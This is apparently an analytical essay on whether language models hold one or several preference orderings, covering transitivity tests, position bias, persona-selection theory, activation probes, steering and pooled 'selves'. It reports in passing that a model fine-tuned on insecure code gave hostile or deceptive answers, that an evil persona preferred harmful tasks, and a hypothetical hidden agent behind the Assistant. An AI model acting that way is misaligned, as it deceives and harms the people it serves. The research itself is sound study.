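A single utility function with a large spread for Denver would look much the same. In the earlier example with spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 5, the third option comes last 58% of the time, first 34% and in between 8%. Counting these as separate orderings would give an effective number of 2.4, even though only the position of one uncertain item changes.

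A single ordering can also reflect a lack of knowledge. OLMo 3 7B has one ordering for half-lives, and the paper suggests that a model that knows nothing useful about a subject may produce one uninformative ranking. Models with partial knowledge look more divided than those that have none.

The same method produced the counts for the moral dilemmas, so we can't conclude from those counts alone that a model has several sets of values. The differences between the orderings are more informative. The two largest human orderings differ on many kinds of people at once, and the pattern makes sense, since one gives priority to the vulnerable and the other to people with status. Two orderings that differ mainly in where they place one item look more like confusion. Gemma 3's orderings are hard to classify by this standard, because one of them favors saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child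 in a stroller.

The method also uses only the total wins for each pair, so it can't show whether the same ordering determines a model's choices throughout a conversation.

### Which of two wrongs is worse?

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two situations is morally worse, told them to answer "1" or "2", and read the probability of each answer from the model before it produced any text. This gives an exact probability from a single run, without sampling. They turned off reasoning in all five models because these probabilities are only available before a model starts reasoning.

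In each situation, someone breaks one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one set, for example, a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture (physical care), a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon (fairness), and an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty). Each set has seven situations, which make 21 pairs. The six sets range from more to less severe, and every model judged each set in both presentation orders, giving 60 sets of choices.

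The researchers checked each set against three standards. The loosest requires a single ordering that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. The second raises that threshold to 90%. The third requires a weighted mixture of orderings that reproduces all 21 probabilities. To test it, they had a computer search for suitable weights across all 5,040 possible orderings of seven principles. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets met each standard.

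| Model | One ordering, at least 50% | One ordering, at least 90% | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

60% of the sets fit one ordering, usually a weakly held one, and 22% fit some mixture of orderings. Wasson and colleagues see this as a sign that most of these models don't weigh moral values consistently. But 60% is far above chance, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choice among seven options contain no cycle. The failures are also often slight. In 15 of the 24 sets that don't fit one ordering, the detailed results list a cycle in only one of the 35 groups of three options.

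### Why a steady chooser can fail the mixture test

The figures of 60% and 22% do not by themselves show that one ordering describes these models better than several do, because the mixture standard is harder to meet. Si calculated that with three options, 75% of all possible combinations of probabilities fit one noisy ordering whose error rate can differ from pair to pair, while 67% fit a mixture. The mixture standard was also stricter with four and five options.

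The test is even stricter when it uses exact probabilities. Suppose a model picks *x* over *y* 99% of the time, *y* over *z* 99% of the time, and *x* over *z* 95% of the time. Its choices are very consistent, but they break the triangle inequality because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. This seems to happen in practice. At least three of the eight sets that met the 90% standard, two from GPT-5.2 and one from Llama 4, failed the mixture test, though it would be unreasonable to call those models incoherent on those questions.

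The computer's numerical tolerance determines how small a miss counts as a failure, but the paper prints a placeholder symbol instead of its value. The paper also doesn't report how far the 47 failing sets were from the nearest mixture. Those distances would show whether the mixture account is badly wrong or only slightly off.

A further problem starts at seven options. Si describes a chooser with one ordering of seven items who picks the better of two items barely more than half the time if they are one or two places apart, and almost always if they are further apart. This chooser satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, the strictest of the three rules. Yet no mixture of orderings can produce these choices, because the orderings would have to disagree about nearly every close pair while agreeing about every distant one. Choices among seven principles can therefore fail the mixture test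 even if they come from a very orderly single ranking.

Tests on people have been less strict. Regenwetter and colleagues counted a miss only if it was statistically significant, and with 20 answers per pair they could not have detected a miss of three points.

An earlier study from the same laboratory as the moral test, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), also allowed for sampling error and found far fewer failures of transitivity. It tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of simple gambles, with the odds and prizes written in six ways. It compared how well the answers fitted one ordering, a mixture of orderings, and a model that allows any pattern of choices. Of 600 comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence against a transitive model, and all 11 came from versions that Meta had trained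 to chat.

That contrast comes partly from method. Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both presentation orders, which makes position bias look like random choice. Random choice is compatible with both one ordering and a mixture of orderings, so truly random answers also pass the test. This may be partly why the versions without chat training never failed it.

### Orderings made of position bias

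Wasson and colleagues analyzed the two presentation orders separately. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, swapping the two situations changed the ranking of the principles or the cycles among them. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, giving the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok gave different results at every level.

Some of the changes are nearly complete reversals. In the detailed results, swapping the situations reversed the model's preference on 20 of the 21 pairs at one level of severity each for Llama 4, Gemini and Grok. The model kept choosing the same position, almost regardless of what the situations were. Yet all six of these sets count as fitting one ordering, and one of them is Grok's only set to meet the 90% standard.

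Position bias can easily look like an ordering. If an experimenter always lists care before fairness and fairness before loyalty, a model that picks whatever comes first will appear to rank them in that order with perfect consistency. When the experimenter swaps the situations, the same habit produces the opposite ranking. The 60% figure therefore includes some orderings that come from position bias rather than moral preferences.

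### What averaging adds

Researchers often average a model's answers across questions or presentation orders before analyzing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both one ordering and a mixture of orderings. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets had. All four models put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, much as people do.

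The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, and for mixtures the mathematics supports them. If every set fits a mixture, the average must fit one too, because it combines their orderings. But sets that fail can also average to one that passes. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *x* over *z* with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60% in one presentation order, and 10%, 10% and 40% in the other. Neither set fits a mixture, but their average, 50% for every pair, does. A pass after averaging is therefore weak evidence for a mixture.

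Averaging can make choices fit a single ordering better or worse. In the paper's example, one set of choices has probabilities of 90%, 60% and 90% for the same three pairs, and another has 20%, 90% and 0%. Each set follows an ordering, but their averages of 55%, 75% and 45% form a cycle.

The averaged ranking may reflect a real tendency, because averaging over both orders removes much of the position bias and averaging over different situations removes quirks of individual sentences. The paper reports that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' rankings on individual sets. Its detailed results contradict this for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level of severity in both orders. Even if the tendency is real, the models may be responding to how bad each act is rather than to the principle it breaks, since people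 rated the physical-care violations as more serious than the loyalty violations in every set.

Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity separately for each wording and order, but they fitted their mixtures to totals from all eight combinations. Some of the orderings they found may therefore come from adding together answers to different prompts. If each wording brought out a different ordering, there would still be several orderings, but the wording, rather than a random draw, would determine which one the model used.

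### How both results can hold

Like Thurstone's model, the Bradley–Terry model amounts to adding random noise to each item's score, so even one Bradley–Terry component is a mixture of orderings, most of them similar. Choosing by coin toss is equivalent to an equal mixture of any ordering and its reverse. The whole model that Chawla and colleagues fitted therefore belongs to the family that Wasson and colleagues tested, and it always obeys the triangle inequality. As Doignon and Rexhep note, mathematicians have known since 1960 that random utility models and mixtures of orderings predict the same choices between pairs. If the seven open-weight models failed the mixture test as often as the other five did, no number of orderings could reproduce their choices exactly.

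A mixture of orderings can predict choices better than a single ordering even when it can't reproduce them exactly. In a three-option cycle with 80% majorities, for example, the best single Bradley–Terry ordering predicts 50% for every pair. The best mixture predicts two-thirds for each majority, which is still wrong but reduces the average squared error by 80%. Chawla and colleagues show that the mixture often predicts better, while Wasson and colleagues ask whether it is exactly right.

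The studies also have no models in common, and their models answered in different ways. Some of the seven open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B, write out their reasoning before they choose, so random draws early in that reasoning could determine which ordering they use. The moral test doesn't allow such draws before the choice, so its results are evidence against a mixture in the first step of an answer but don't show whether selves alternate in longer answers.

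If random draws during reasoning select between orderings, reasoning models should have more orderings than models that answer immediately. The estimates only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20B have more than one ordering on every task, while the two Gemma models usually have one. But Qwen 2.5 14B, which isn't a reasoning model, also has several orderings on most tasks.

A fair comparison would test all the accounts on the same models and questions. An experimenter could read exact choice probabilities under one fixed prompt, fit both a mixture of a few orderings and a single utility function with unequal noise, and compare their errors on held-out pairs. Repeating this with the options swapped would show which orderings only reflect position bias. Neither study has run this comparison, so the evidence favors several orderings only over a single ordering with the simplest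 kind of noise.

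## What changes inside the model when its preferences change?

Even if several preference orderings fit a model's choices better than a single ordering, the network might not contain a separate evaluator for each one. A model that is cautious under one prompt and bold under another might have two evaluators and a switch that the prompt sets, or one evaluator with an adjustable setting for risk. If both designs produce the same rankings, an experimenter can't tell them apart from the model's choices alone, however many questions they ask.

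*R²A* (2026) describes behavior in a way that covers both designs. Written as a sum, the probability of a response to a prompt *x* is

P(response | *x*) = Σ_z q(*z* | *x*) P(response | *x*, *z*)

where *z* is a persona, q(*z* | *x*) is the chance that the prompt selects it, and the last term is the chance of the response once it has. The paper notes that this formula does not require the network to have separate parts for selecting a persona and for enacting it.

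*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example that concerns knowledge instead of preferences. A model can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to enact a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who answers honestly, whenever the Olympics come up. Its answers would be the same in both cases.

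The designs respond differently to interference. Altering a shared evaluator should change the model's choices under both prompts, while altering an evaluator that only the cautious persona uses should not affect the bold persona's choices. Researchers can test this in a language model because they can read and change its activations, the lists of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer as it processes each token.

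### One character among many

The persona selection model is an account of where an AI assistant's character comes from. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate people, fictional characters and machines because this helps it predict the text they produce. Post-training, the stage that turns the network into a product, then favors and refines one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. The prompt can still change which character the model enacts or which traits the Assistant has.

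Their best evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) recounts how researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to about half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who quietly slips security holes into code is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The broad hostility doesn't appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for the same insecure code. This fits their explanation, since writing such code on request is no sign of malice.

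Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Some activation patterns that occur when a model reads ordinary text featuring sarcastic or secretive people will make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive if researchers inject them. Marks and colleagues caution that the patterns a model reuses from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate how common they are.

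Under this account, gain and loss wording could matter in two ways, though the account makes no specific prediction about it. The Assistant resembles a person, and people choose differently when a question mentions deaths, so the model may predict that the Assistant would too. In that case, one character produces the whole framing effect. Alternatively, the wording may be a clue to who is speaking, and so bring out a different character. Bose's result, in which the human pattern appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned a framing experiment, could fit either explanation.

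Marks and colleagues also allow for behavior that no sensible character would show. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining conflicting information about the Assistant, as an actor might after receiving contradictory directions. Position bias could have a similar explanation. But their account is hard to test with preference reversals alone, because it can attribute a reversal to one character, a change of character, or a badly played character.

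### Is there one agent behind all the characters?

On a rival view, the network itself is an agent with its own goals and only plays the Assistant. People call this hidden agent a shoggoth, after a monster from horror fiction, and draw the Assistant as its mask. If this view is right, the network could have a single set of preferences even when the characters it plays disagree.

Marks and colleagues place this view at one end of a range. At the other end is the view that the network runs characters like an operating system and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. For example, training a model to keep users engaged could teach it to switch to whichever character holds their attention.

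Models mostly show no sign of a hidden agent when they write outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file, as a network with no goals of its own would.

Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant solving a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model usually chooses, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favored the preferred task across 50 versions of the test, while the model before post-training gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

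The model was continuing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. It could also mean that post-training made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, or that the model learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to choose between these explanations.

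The research agenda *On the functional self of LLMs* sets out three possibilities: a lasting self that differs from the Assistant, a self that is simply the Assistant, or no self beneath the personas. One hint it cites of a distinct self is that models describe their goals differently when they answer in a format that post-training didn't cover. This is weak evidence, because a model with no self beneath its personas should also answer differently when the format brings out a different persona.

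### Finding a preference in the activations

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the activations of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, such as solving a math problem or writing a story, and had it choose one of each pair to complete. They then used these choices to fit a utility to each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues did for outcomes.

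Next, they trained a linear probe, which is a formula that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations:

predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and tasks whose activations lie further along it have higher predicted utility.

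On tasks left out of the training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the training included no tasks on the same topic. A probe that used only the subject of each task might also do well, since models tend to prefer some kinds of task to others. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a comparison probe on a separate network that only represents the meaning of text, and it predicted the utilities less well.

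A better check is to change the preference while keeping the task the same. The experimenters changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a particular subject, and compared how much the probe's score shifted for each of 50 tasks. The task that matched the subject had the largest shift in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. So one sentence can change the preferences that the probe measures, though a sentence about someone's tastes is relevant information and not just a frame.

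### An evil persona and the same direction

One test used a persona who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and supplied responses that carried them out. With no persona in the prompt, the probe in Gemma scored the harmful item in each pair 4.52 lower on average than the harmless one. With the evil persona, it scored the harmful item 1.15 higher. The comparison probe scored the harmless item higher in both cases, by 3.23 without the persona and 1.01 with it.

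The evil persona fully reversed the gap only in Gemma, and only when the experimenters read the activations at the end of the response. It shrank the gap without reversing it in Gemma at the end of the request, and in Qwen at both points.

They then applied the probe, trained only on the default Assistant's choices, to six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15, so the predictions of a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes would correlate slightly negatively with them. The actual correlation was +0.24. This is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation, but a positive correlation is hard to explain if each persona uses entirely separate machinery.

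In every other pairing of personas, too, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Training a probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised its average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. The personas therefore seem to share more than a probe trained on any one of them can detect.

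The researchers tested whether the probe's direction affects choices by using steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. They added the probe's direction at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. In Gemma's default persona, this moved the share of choices going to the first task from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to 99% at the strongest positive one. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Across the six other personas, the share moved from about 5% to 95% on average, and steering could make the evil persona pick the harmless task.

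That last result is evidence against the idea that the direction only represents obedience to the persona prompt, because more obedience should have pushed the evil persona toward harm whichever task the experimenters favored. (They settled on the strongest setting after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory.)

### A shared evaluator or a shared scoreboard?

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the personas share some but not all of their preference machinery, but their results don't show which part is shared. The network could have a separate evaluator for each persona, with all of their outputs represented along the same direction in its activations. A probe that reads this direction would then work for every persona, and changing the activations along it would change the model's choices under any of them. To rule this out, researchers would need to trace how the network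 computes the score under each persona.

How much personas share may also depend on how the model acquired them. When the researchers further trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe did not work on the new persona. Its predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist did little better on the Assistant, at +0.05. Each probe worked well on its own persona. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the Assistant's probe worked on all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may have to reuse machinery that larger ones can keep separate. With so few models, the difference could as easily come from the training method or the characters.

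Steering controlled choices only in Gemma. The same methods had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better.

The study also tested whether a single Assistant-like agent underlies every persona. If so, a probe trained on the slacker and applied to the contrarian should make errors that lean toward the Assistant's preferences. The errors leaned mostly toward the persona the probe was trained on. After the researchers accounted for both personas in each pair, what remained most resembled the mathematician's utilities, followed by the Assistant's, which were about level with those of two other personas. They report no clear center independent of the personas.

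This is evidence against a hidden self that resembles the Assistant, but the test could miss a hidden agent whose preferences were unlike those of all seven personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) finds that the Assistant has a distinct place in a model's internal representations, and that when a model seems to recognize its own writing, it is recognizing the Assistant's. But a model could use the Assistant as its reference point for identifying text without giving every character the Assistant's values.

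### Does a change of wording change the persona?

Turning an assistant into a sadist is a far bigger change than replacing "200 people will be saved" with "400 people will die". Gilg and colleagues didn't test gain and loss wording, and they randomized the order of the tasks instead of studying its effect. As one small change, they added the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." before 200 of the tasks. Gemma's utilities with and without it correlated at 0.975. If both sets follow bell curves, they rank roughly 7% of pairs in opposite orders, and measurement error could account for some of that.

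In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how far a prompt moves a model's persona. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations in each role. These averages form what they call a persona space, in which only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, account for 70% of the differences between roles. The main direction, the Assistant Axis, runs from fantastical characters to the default Assistant and similar professional roles, such as reviewer and analyst.

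The researchers then tracked the models' positions along this axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, and drifted away when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Their position depended mostly on the latest message. Clearly defined tasks kept them near the Assistant, while requests to write in a particular voice moved them away.

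Both wordings of the disease problem set a clearly defined task, so both should leave the model near its default persona. A vlog script requires the model to adopt a voice, so a change of persona is a more plausible explanation for the shifts across writing tasks. However, the axis measures only how far a character is from the Assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, and a cautious consultant and a bold one might both be close. Rewording a question could therefore switch the model from one consultant to the other while hardly changing its position on the axis.

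*ContextEcho* (2026) reports that some models drift from their usual persona in long coding sessions, mostly in their tone and how they describe themselves. A single reminder largely restores the persona. Most framing experiments use a fresh conversation and a short prompt, so this drift can't explain their results.

### What happens inside when a frame changes the answer

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, examined activations under frames closer to ordinary ones. They gave three small models choices about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting duties, then rewrote the scenarios or options in three ways. One stressed particular values, another presented one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term, and the third described one option more vividly. The table shows how often each model's majority answer changed. The second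 figure in each cell is the rate for plain paraphrases, a baseline for how unstable the answers were without reframing.

| Rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses particular values | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Immediate or long-term consequences | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| More vivid description | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

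Vivid wording changed the answers no more often than a paraphrase did. The other two rewrites had clear effects, but they sometimes changed the options themselves. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader could reasonably want to censor the first but not the second.

Hwang and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as though that layer were the last, to find where in the network the answers diverged. Cases where the rewrite changed the answer separated from the other cases in the middle and later layers. Under the time frame, words such as "immediate" and "instantly" also scored higher in Mistral. This suggests that the wording made urgency more prominent, which can be explained without assuming that the model took on a new character.

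The late separation is limited evidence about where the change begins. A changed answer means that the final scores for A and B have swapped places, so the two groups must differ by the last layer. Early layers often contain little that this method can read as an answer. Beckmann and Butlin report that steering a model's persona works in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. A change of persona in the middle layers could therefore also produce differences that become visible only in later layers.

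Finding a frame in the activations doesn't prove that it drives the choice. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether a model gambles differently after a loss that is final than after one that exists only on paper. A probe could identify from the activations which kind of loss the prompt described, but steering along the probe's direction didn't change how much risk the model took.

Explicit personas may not be the strongest influence on choices. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) summarizes research showing that the story surrounding a task explains several times more of the variation in behavior than the persona a prompt assigns. In the dictator games that Cook and colleagues ran, changing the story also often mattered more than changing the player. Someone who believes a model has several selves could reply that a story calls up a character more effectively than a job title does,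 but that reply is unconvincing when the only change is one word in the description of a gamble.

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which stops a model's activations from falling below a set level along the Assistant Axis. An experimenter could use it for a more direct test by giving a model both versions of the disease problem with the cap on and off. If the model's answers to the two versions differed just as much with the cap on, drift away from the Assistant could not be the cause. The model could still be switching between two Assistant-like characters, but detecting that would require probes for traits such as caution.

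### Could a region of persona space be a mind?

Beckmann and Butlin, who also co-wrote the preference study, ask which parts of a language model's activity would belong to one mind, if it has minds at all. A natural candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation. They add two candidates based on regions of persona space. In the first, a mind lasts only while the conversation stays in one region, so a conversation that moves from the Assistant to an evil persona contains two minds, one after the other. In the second, a mind is the machinery behind a region, and the same mind returns in every conversation that enters that region.

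Both proposals work best if persona space has distinct regions that a model tends to settle into and resists leaving, and the second seems to require them. The evidence for such a region is strongest for the Assistant. There is also some evidence for the evil persona, since training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous sports advice shift a model in nearly the same direction. Many roles seem shallower. For example, a model can play Charles Darwin convincingly while its internal representation of what is true stays largely the same.

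Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a persona persists. In a long conversation, Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a conscious being. They edited the stored activations from its earlier replies, moving them toward the Assistant, without changing the text. When they asked the model who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten runs, and the edited version called itself a language model in all ten. The persona therefore carries over through stored activations as well as through the text. This is one way a persona could keep governing choices during a conversation.

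Small movements within a region would count as something like changes of mood, which Schelling also refused to treat as separate selves. If the model stays in the Assistant's region under both gain and loss wording, even a large framing effect involves only one mind on this proposal. If the regions have no natural boundaries, the number of minds depends on where someone draws the lines. A continuous space would also fit the single evaluator with an adjustable setting at least as well as it fits several selves.

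One objection to the claim that a new mind begins when a model switches persona is that people survive changes of character. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, but people usually think of him as the same man. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Gage's body keeps him the same person, whereas a language model has no comparable body. A harder problem, which they concede, is that the new persona keeps access to everything the old one processed in the conversation, so a mind that began at the switch would start with another mind's memories.

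Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that a character is distinct from whatever has it. Another model, or a person writing a parody, can reproduce Claude's manner without being Claude, and a conversation can continue after that manner has gone. Loi accepts that a region of activations might explain why a character is recognizable, but denies that this alone is enough to determine where one mind ends and another begins. So even if describing a choice in terms of losses reliably moved a model into a region associated with bolder choices, we would know that its character had changed, but not whether a second mind had replaced the first.

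## Do shifting preferences make a model a composite agent, and who is the player in a game?

Two partners in a firm who disagree about suppliers could toss a coin each morning to decide who places that day's orders, or they could settle on a supplier both find acceptable. The firm has two sets of preferences either way, but each order reflects both only if the partners compromise. A language model can likewise have several selves without being composed of them. The difference matters when predicting what the model will do in a trade, a negotiation or a vote.

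### A lottery among selves

Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament, in which a weighted combination of perspectives produces each answer. They suggest that these perspectives come from the millions of people who wrote the training text and from the annotators who judged answers in post-training.

Apart from coin tosses, though, their mixture lets one randomly drawn set of scores decide each comparison. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. (In a footnote, Chawla and colleagues add that models behave only as if they had these orderings, so they make no claim about the mechanism.)

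Picking one self at random to make each choice is a kind of rule, but it combines the selves only in the totals over many choices. Each individual choice follows one self's ranking, whereas a parliament can pass a bill that is nobody's first choice. Mixture models predict choices well, but this supports at most the view that selves take turns. A composite agent in the fuller sense needs a rule that lets several selves influence the same choice.

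### Two ways to pool preferences

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare two such rules. Let P_i(*o*) be the probability that member *i* of the group would choose outcome *o*, and let β_i be that member's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

P(*o*) = Σ_i β_i P_i(*o*)

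Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, after raising each to the power of its member's weight:

P(*o*) = (1/*Z*) Π_i P_i(*o*)^β_i

Here *Z* is whatever number makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a model has two equally weighted selves and can fund a library, a forest or a clinic. Both selves usually choose the library. The forest self sometimes prefers the forest and almost never the clinic, and the clinic self is the opposite. (The numbers follow a construction that Lee and colleagues use in one of their proofs.)

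| Project | Forest self | Clinic self | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| Forest | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.1% |
| Clinic | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1.1% |

The logarithmic pool first gives the forest √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01, the clinic 0.01 and the library 0.899. Dividing each value by their total, 0.919, gives the percentages in the table. An option needs support from both selves to do well, and if either self gives it a probability of zero, its pooled probability is also zero.

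Linear pooling is a random dictatorship because it gives the same results as drawing a self at random and letting it choose. It never gives the library a higher probability than the selves give it on average, even though the library is the obvious compromise.

One network could do both logarithmic and linear pooling. It computes token probabilities by exponentiating scores, so adding several sets of scores for the next token amounts to logarithmic pooling. But if a random draw early in a long answer determines which character is speaking, the finished answers from many runs form a linear pool.

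### When does every member gain?

Lee and colleagues define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that likes cats, for example, assigns a high probability to observations of petting a cat. An outcome's utility to an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to it. They chose this measure because training rewards a network for assigning high log-probability to the text it sees.

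A member benefits from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. In the example, the forest self's expected utility is −0.33 when it acts alone, −0.20 under the logarithmic pool and −0.56 under the linear pool. The figures for the clinic self are the same, so both selves gain from logarithmic pooling and lose from linear pooling.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never help one member without hurting another. Logarithmic pooling can help every member when there are at least three outcomes, but some groups are incompatible, meaning at least one member loses no matter how the members are weighted.

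In the example, the pool helps mainly by making the choice less random, which a self could do without a partner. The forest self would do better than in the pool by always choosing the library, which has a utility of −0.11. Halving its own temperature would raise its expected utility to −0.13, which also beats the pool.

The theory also doesn't show how many members a model has. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of different members, much as enough orderings can explain any pattern of choices. If someone divides a member further, a change that benefits the member need not benefit its parts. The members also need not match any recognizable persona or circuit in a real network.

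Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Suppose developers increase the weight of a friendly member, "Luigi", while keeping the model's overall behavior almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues prove that an opposing member, "Waluigi", must then gain weight to offset the increase. But this holds only if no other friendly member loses weight, since such a loss could offset the increase just as well.

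### Two options leave no room for a compromise

Most of the evidence on framing effects in models comes from choices between two options. In that format, no logarithmic pool of two differing members can help one without hurting the other. If member *i* picks the safe option with probability *x*_i and the pool picks it with probability *x*, the member's gain is

Δ_i = (*x* − *x*_i) ln[*x*_i / (1 − *x*_i)]

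The pool's probability always falls between those of its two members. The earlier cautious and bold selves pick the safe option 90% and 10% of the time. With equal weights, their pool picks it 50% of the time, and each self loses 0.88. If the bold self is replaced by one that picks the safe option 60% of the time, the pool picks it 79% of the time. The new self gains 0.08, but the cautious self still loses 0.25.

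A model choosing between A and B could still be a composite agent, but the choice offers no third option on which its selves could agree. If the model chooses each option 50% of the time, that could come from a lottery between the cautious and bold selves, from a logarithmic pool of them, or from a single self choosing at random.

### Paying for a change of wording

How selves combine matters when someone can profit from a model's inconsistency. Suppose a model manages $600 for a client and holds a risky contract, with a one-in-three chance of preserving all the money and a two-in-three chance of losing it. A trading partner offers a safe contract that preserves $200, and charges $10 for every swap. The model has the same value function as the chooser in the earlier disease example, with σ = 0.87 and no loss aversion.

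The partner words the first offer as a gain. For $10, the model can keep $190 for certain instead of having a one-in-three chance of keeping $600. The sure amount is worth 190^0.87 = 96.1 and the gamble is worth 600^0.87 / 3 = 87.1, so the model swaps.

The partner then offers to reverse the trade, and words the offer as a loss. Counting the fee, the model can either lose $410 for certain or pay another $10 and face a two-in-three chance of losing $620 and a one-in-three chance of losing only the $20 in fees. The sure loss is worth −187.6 and the gamble is worth −183.7, so the model swaps back. It now holds the contract it started with and is $20 poorer.

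Economists call this a money pump. It works on any preference that reverses with the wording, whatever the cause. The model in the example has a single value function and can still be exploited this way, so vulnerability to a money pump is not evidence of several selves.

A stable compromise between selves would refuse at least one of the trades. Let *U* be the value that the compromise gives each contract, in dollars, and let *c* be the fee. To accept both trades, it would need

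*U*(safe) − *c* > *U*(risky) and *U*(risky) − *c* > *U*(safe)

Adding these gives −2*c* > 0, which is impossible for a positive fee. But this holds only if the compromise is stable. If the wording changes the weights of the selves, the values change too and the pump works again. The rule for combining the selves also has to produce an ordering. Selves in a voting paradox would pay to go around their cycle even if the wording never changed.

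The table shows what different players would pay if the partner made 100 offers, each for the contract the player doesn't hold. It assumes that the $10 fee never deters a player from taking the contract it prefers at that moment and doesn't change the error rate.

| Player | Expected fees |
|---|---|
| One stable ordering, or a stable compromise, without errors | At most $10 |
| One ordering that favors the safe contract, with errors on 10% of offers | About $180 |
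| A cautious and a bold self, with an equal chance of deciding each offer | About $500 |
| A preference that always follows the partner's wording | $1,000 |

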